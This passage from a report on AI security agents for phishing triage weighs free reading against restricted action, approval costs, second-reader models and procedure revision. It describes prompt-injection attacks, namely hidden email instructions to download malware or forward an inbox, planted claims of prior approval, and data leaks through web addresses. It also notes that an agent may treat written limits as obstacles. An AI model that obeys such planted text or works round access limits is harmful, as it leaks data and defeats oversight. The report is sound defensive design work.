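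"Looking" also needs a definition that excludes what happened to Medicare. One workable definition is reading records through access the agent's organisation has deliberately granted, without changing anything that anyone else relies on. Access controls have to enforce this limit, because an agent determined to finish its research may treat a written limit as one more obstacle.

#### Investigation sometimes requires action

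Besides reading stored records, investigators open links, run suspicious files on spare machines and ask people what they clicked. An agent that could only read those records would sometimes have to leave the decisive question unanswered.

It is more useful to sort these steps by their effects than by whether they count as reading or writing.

| Step | What it could reveal | Possible harm | Suitable limit |
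|---|---|---|---|
| Search an employee's sign-in records | A login from an unfamiliar place | The agent sees private data | Allow, and log every search |
| Open the link in the email | What the page asks for | The attacker learns that someone is investigating | Use an isolated browser with no company login |
| Run an attachment | Whether it is malware | It infects other machines | Use a disposable machine with no network |
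| Ask the employee what she clicked | Whether she approved an app | It takes a minute of her time | Use a standard message |
| Disable the app | Whether the strange activity stops | It interrupts legitimate work | Require approval, or fix the conditions in advance |

The first four steps can be safe enough for an agent to take freely if the company sets up the right environment. Disabling the app is different because it affects people who had nothing to do with the investigation.

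Access is a harder problem, because security teams try to give each agent only what its task requires, and an agent looking for unforeseen threats can't know in advance which records it will need. A company could compromise by letting the agent read everything about one employee, but only while her ticket is open. The system should check that permission each time the agent uses it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only when the agent starts up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

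#### Waiting for approval costs time

An attacker with access to a mailbox can do more damage every hour. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the harm done in each hour of delay, t the number of hours an approval takes, and C the cost of acting against something harmless. If the analyst would always have made the right decision, the agent should act without waiting when

pLt > (1 − p)C

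Suppose each hour of access creates two hours of clean-up work, approval takes four hours, and wrongly disabling an app costs three hours of work. The agent should then disable the app whenever it is more than 27% sure that the app is malicious. If the proposed action is to wipe an employee's laptop, at a cost of 40 hours, it should be more than 83% sure. (These figures are invented.)

By this reasoning, a company could let its agent immediately take a few reversible actions that cause little disruption. That widens what the agent may do, but only to named actions under stated conditions, so it is closer to adding a step to the playbook than to letting the agent act at its own discretion. It would also meet CISA's call for faster containment.

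Faster approval is an alternative to letting the agent act alone. If an analyst answered within 15 minutes, the agent would have to be 86% sure before it made sense to act without approval.

The formula depends on an honest estimate of p. In the earlier calculation based on SIR-Bench, only about 29% of the attacks that Amazon's agent reported would be real if 90% of alerts were false. That is barely high enough to justify disabling an app and far too low to justify wiping a laptop. Attackers could also plant evidence against an app that the company needs, such as its real payroll system, to get it disabled automatically, and C should be higher to account for this risk.

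#### Reading exposes the agent to planted instructions

The more an agent reads, the more likely it is to read something an attacker wrote for it. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

The effect of such an instruction depends mainly on what the agent can do. An agent with no tool for downloading or sending anything can't obey an order to do so. But an agent with "read-only" access may still be able to send out private data. If it can open any web address, it can put the data in the address, and the site's owner will see it in the request. The network restrictions that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend are therefore as important for an agent that only reads as for one that makes changes.

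Planted text can also influence an agent some time after the agent reads it. Zhou and colleagues describe research in which an instruction such as "skip all safety checks" silently carried over into an agent's later steps. Proposed defences include storing untrusted text separately from the agent's own instructions and labelling text that other agents wrote.

These measures don't protect the agent's verdict. An attacker might hide a line saying that the security team has already approved the app, and the agent might believe it and close the ticket. Reading widely carries this risk even if the agent can't change anything. The company can reduce the risk by treating any text addressed to an AI system as suspicious, because few legitimate emails contain such text. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, models nearly always reported such messages once the user had asked them to.

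### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

Companies that train models face a similar choice between firm rules and judgement for behaviour in general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training, and explained there when it prefers each.

Anthropic thinks rules make a model more predictable, make its violations easier to identify, and make it harder for people to talk it into bad behaviour. Rules also don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But they can't anticipate every situation, and following one where it no longer serves its purpose can do harm. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a badly fitting rule. If a model had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where that didn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about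 the people it talks to.

Anthropic mostly chose judgement over rules, and it explains its reasons to the model instead of only listing principles. It kept firm rules for a few cases where a mistake would be especially serious, such as helping with weapons that could kill many people. When the model's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. It can still object to an instruction or refuse to take part.

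This is close to the division between looking and acting. The model has wide freedom to form and voice views, but much less to act against the people overseeing it. But the constitution works only as far as training has made the model behave that way, whereas an access control works whatever the model has learned. The Claude models in the 2026 experiments varied a great deal in how often they mentioned a danger outside their task, so a company can't assume that a Claude model's judgement will fill the gaps in a playbook.

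### A closing question

The easiest way to widen what a guided agent notices is to end the procedure by asking it what else was unusual about the case. The agent answers in a separate field that an analyst can search, where it can report what it has already noticed even if that doesn't fit either verdict. The question may also make it look at the case again.

The evidence that vague questions help is weak. Telling agents to be curious barely changed their behaviour, and general reminders to think again did little to help doctors. Specific questions did better, so the phishing agent should have to state what would happen if the employee did everything the email asked. For the payroll email, an accurate answer is that an unknown app could read and send her mail. The question names no type of attack, so it applies equally well to a request to change a supplier's bank details.

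Adding the question takes very little computing time, but someone has to read the answers. In the example with 1,000 reported emails, the guided agent closes 887 tickets as harmless. At 20 seconds each, an analyst would need about five hours to read the answers on those tickets. The company could save some of that time by allowing the answer "nothing", which might also discourage the agent from inventing something to say.

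### A second, unscripted reader

A second model can examine the same case without the playbook. In the phishing example, it would check each ticket the guided agent was about to close, along with the original email and the relevant records, for anything that could harm the company.

Suppose the second reader performs as well as the open-ended agent in the earlier example. The guided agent has already caught the 95 ordinary attacks. The second reader examines the 887 tickets the guided agent would have closed, which include all five consent attacks, and catches four of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 882 harmless emails, or about 88. Checking those false alarms at half an hour each takes 44 hours, or 11 hours for each extra attack caught.

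Replacing the guided agent with the open-ended one is worthwhile only if each missed consent attack creates more than 34 hours of work. Adding the open-ended agent as a second reader lowers that threshold to 11 hours, because the company keeps the procedure's gain on ordinary attacks. The second reader also uses computing time on 887 tickets, but that will usually cost far less than the analysts' hours.

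The calculation assumes that the second reader can find what the first one missed. In the break-even table, a guided agent finds 20% of the threats the procedure doesn't cover, and an open-ended second reader finds 50%. Together they would find 70% if they never found the same threats, 60% if their detections were independent, and only 50% if the second reader found everything the guided agent did. Two copies of one model probably find many of the same threats, since they have the same habits from training.

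The most direct evidence is Shin's test, in which Claude Sonnet caught every urgent problem that GPT-4o mini had left out, though it also raised some false alerts. Using models from different companies may have helped, but Sonnet was also given the problems in plain text, along with the first model's report. Nobody seems to have tested whether a second model does better without the report, which might help it notice an omission or lead it to treat the matter as settled.

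### Free reading with restricted action

Under this design, the agent chooses what to read but needs approval for nearly every change. When the employee reports the payroll email, the scaffold gives the agent read access to her mail, sign-in records and app permissions, and keeps the ticket open for 48 hours because the record of an approved app can take up to a day to appear.

The agent runs the three standard checks, which all come back clean. It then reads the link in full and sees a request for permission to read and send mail, so it checks the employee's list of approved apps and finds one she approved ten minutes before she reported the message. (If the record hasn't appeared yet, the agent looks again the next day.) It asks to search for other employees who have approved the same app, and the system allows a search for that app only.

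The agent can't disable the app. It fills in a request with the app's name, the employees affected, the evidence and the proposed action for an analyst to approve. If the company has authorized the agent in advance to suspend any recently approved app with access to mail, the agent does so immediately and an analyst reviews the decision afterwards.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent has no tool for sending mail and no connection to sites outside an approved list, so it can't obey. The hidden text could still mislead the agent about the app.

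No experiment has compared this design with the alternatives, so the case for it rests mostly on the argument about looking and acting. In SecRespond, agents that read freely missed many backdoors until they were given a written procedure specifying where to look. The phishing agent should therefore run its standard checks before it explores, and those checks should probably include the list of approved apps.

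Its main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. An agent that reads everything about an employee may come across her medical appointments or a complaint about her manager, and the company has to decide what the agent may repeat in a report. Data gathered in one place also attracts attackers. The scaffold becomes more complicated too, because it has to grant and withdraw access for each ticket.

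### Stopping when the facts don't fit

A company can also tell a guided agent to stop and hand over any case that doesn't fit its procedure. For this to work, the agent has to know what a case that fits looks like. For example, it can write down what it expects before each step, then compare that with what it finds.

Some of the nuclear crews in Roth and colleagues' simulations did this without being told to, and so realised that their leak was unusual. The payroll email would pass if the agent made the comparison only at the three checks, because each gives the result expected from a genuine message. The agent can see the mismatch if it considers the whole email. A message about a shared document should lead to a document, but this one leads to a request for access to her mailbox.

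Research on AI systems offers little support so far. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated their exception-handling system in a case study of one agent, which recovered from a mistake in its reasoning. This shows that the system can work, but not how often an agent would recognise that something was wrong. Agents ignored the planted solutions so often that a rule to stop when something surprises them might seldom take effect.

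Escalation also has to keep working when many cases arrive at once, which the Waymo cars' confirmation requests failed to do. If an attacker sent one ambiguous email to 500 employees and each handover took half an hour, the analysts would face 250 hours of work. The agent could group near-identical messages into a single case and put the most potentially harmful cases first. The company must also decide what happens while a case waits. Leaving an email ticket open does little harm if someone has told the employee not to act on the message.

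### Revising the procedure after misses

A team can widen a procedure by examining the threats it missed. For each threat, the team works out whether the agent lacked the data, didn't recognise the warning sign, didn't report it or couldn't respond, and changes the procedure accordingly. The team then runs the new version on old cases to see what else has changed in the agent's behaviour.

Snort provides the best evidence that updating rules works for known attacks. In the experiment that compared old and new rule sets, the new rules clearly did better, but the old ones occasionally caught an attack that the new ones missed. The team should therefore test each revision on attacks that the old version caught.

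Revising a procedure depends on the people who write it hearing about what it missed. The warning from Davis-Besse never got into the procedures at Three Mile Island. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. They also define near-misses, partly because these can expose gaps before anyone is harmed. The Medicare email shows that someone also needs to read the reports promptly.

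Adding a step for every missed threat makes a procedure longer, and *HANDBOOK.md* found that agents follow long handbooks poorly. A team can keep the procedure shorter by checking for effects that many attacks share, such as newly approved apps. This is similar to how nuclear plants used symptom-based procedures. The team should also run each revised check on closed tickets, since the same attacker may have got in before.

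The team can't revise the procedure in response to misses that nobody discovers, so it has to look for them. In the email example, five of the 887 closed tickets hide a consent attack. If analysts fully examined a random 5% of the closed tickets, or 44, it would take 22 hours and give them a 22% chance of including at least one of the five. After ten batches of the same size, the chance would be 92%. If the analysts recognised the attack when they saw it, they would probably learn of the gap without waiting for a victim to report it.
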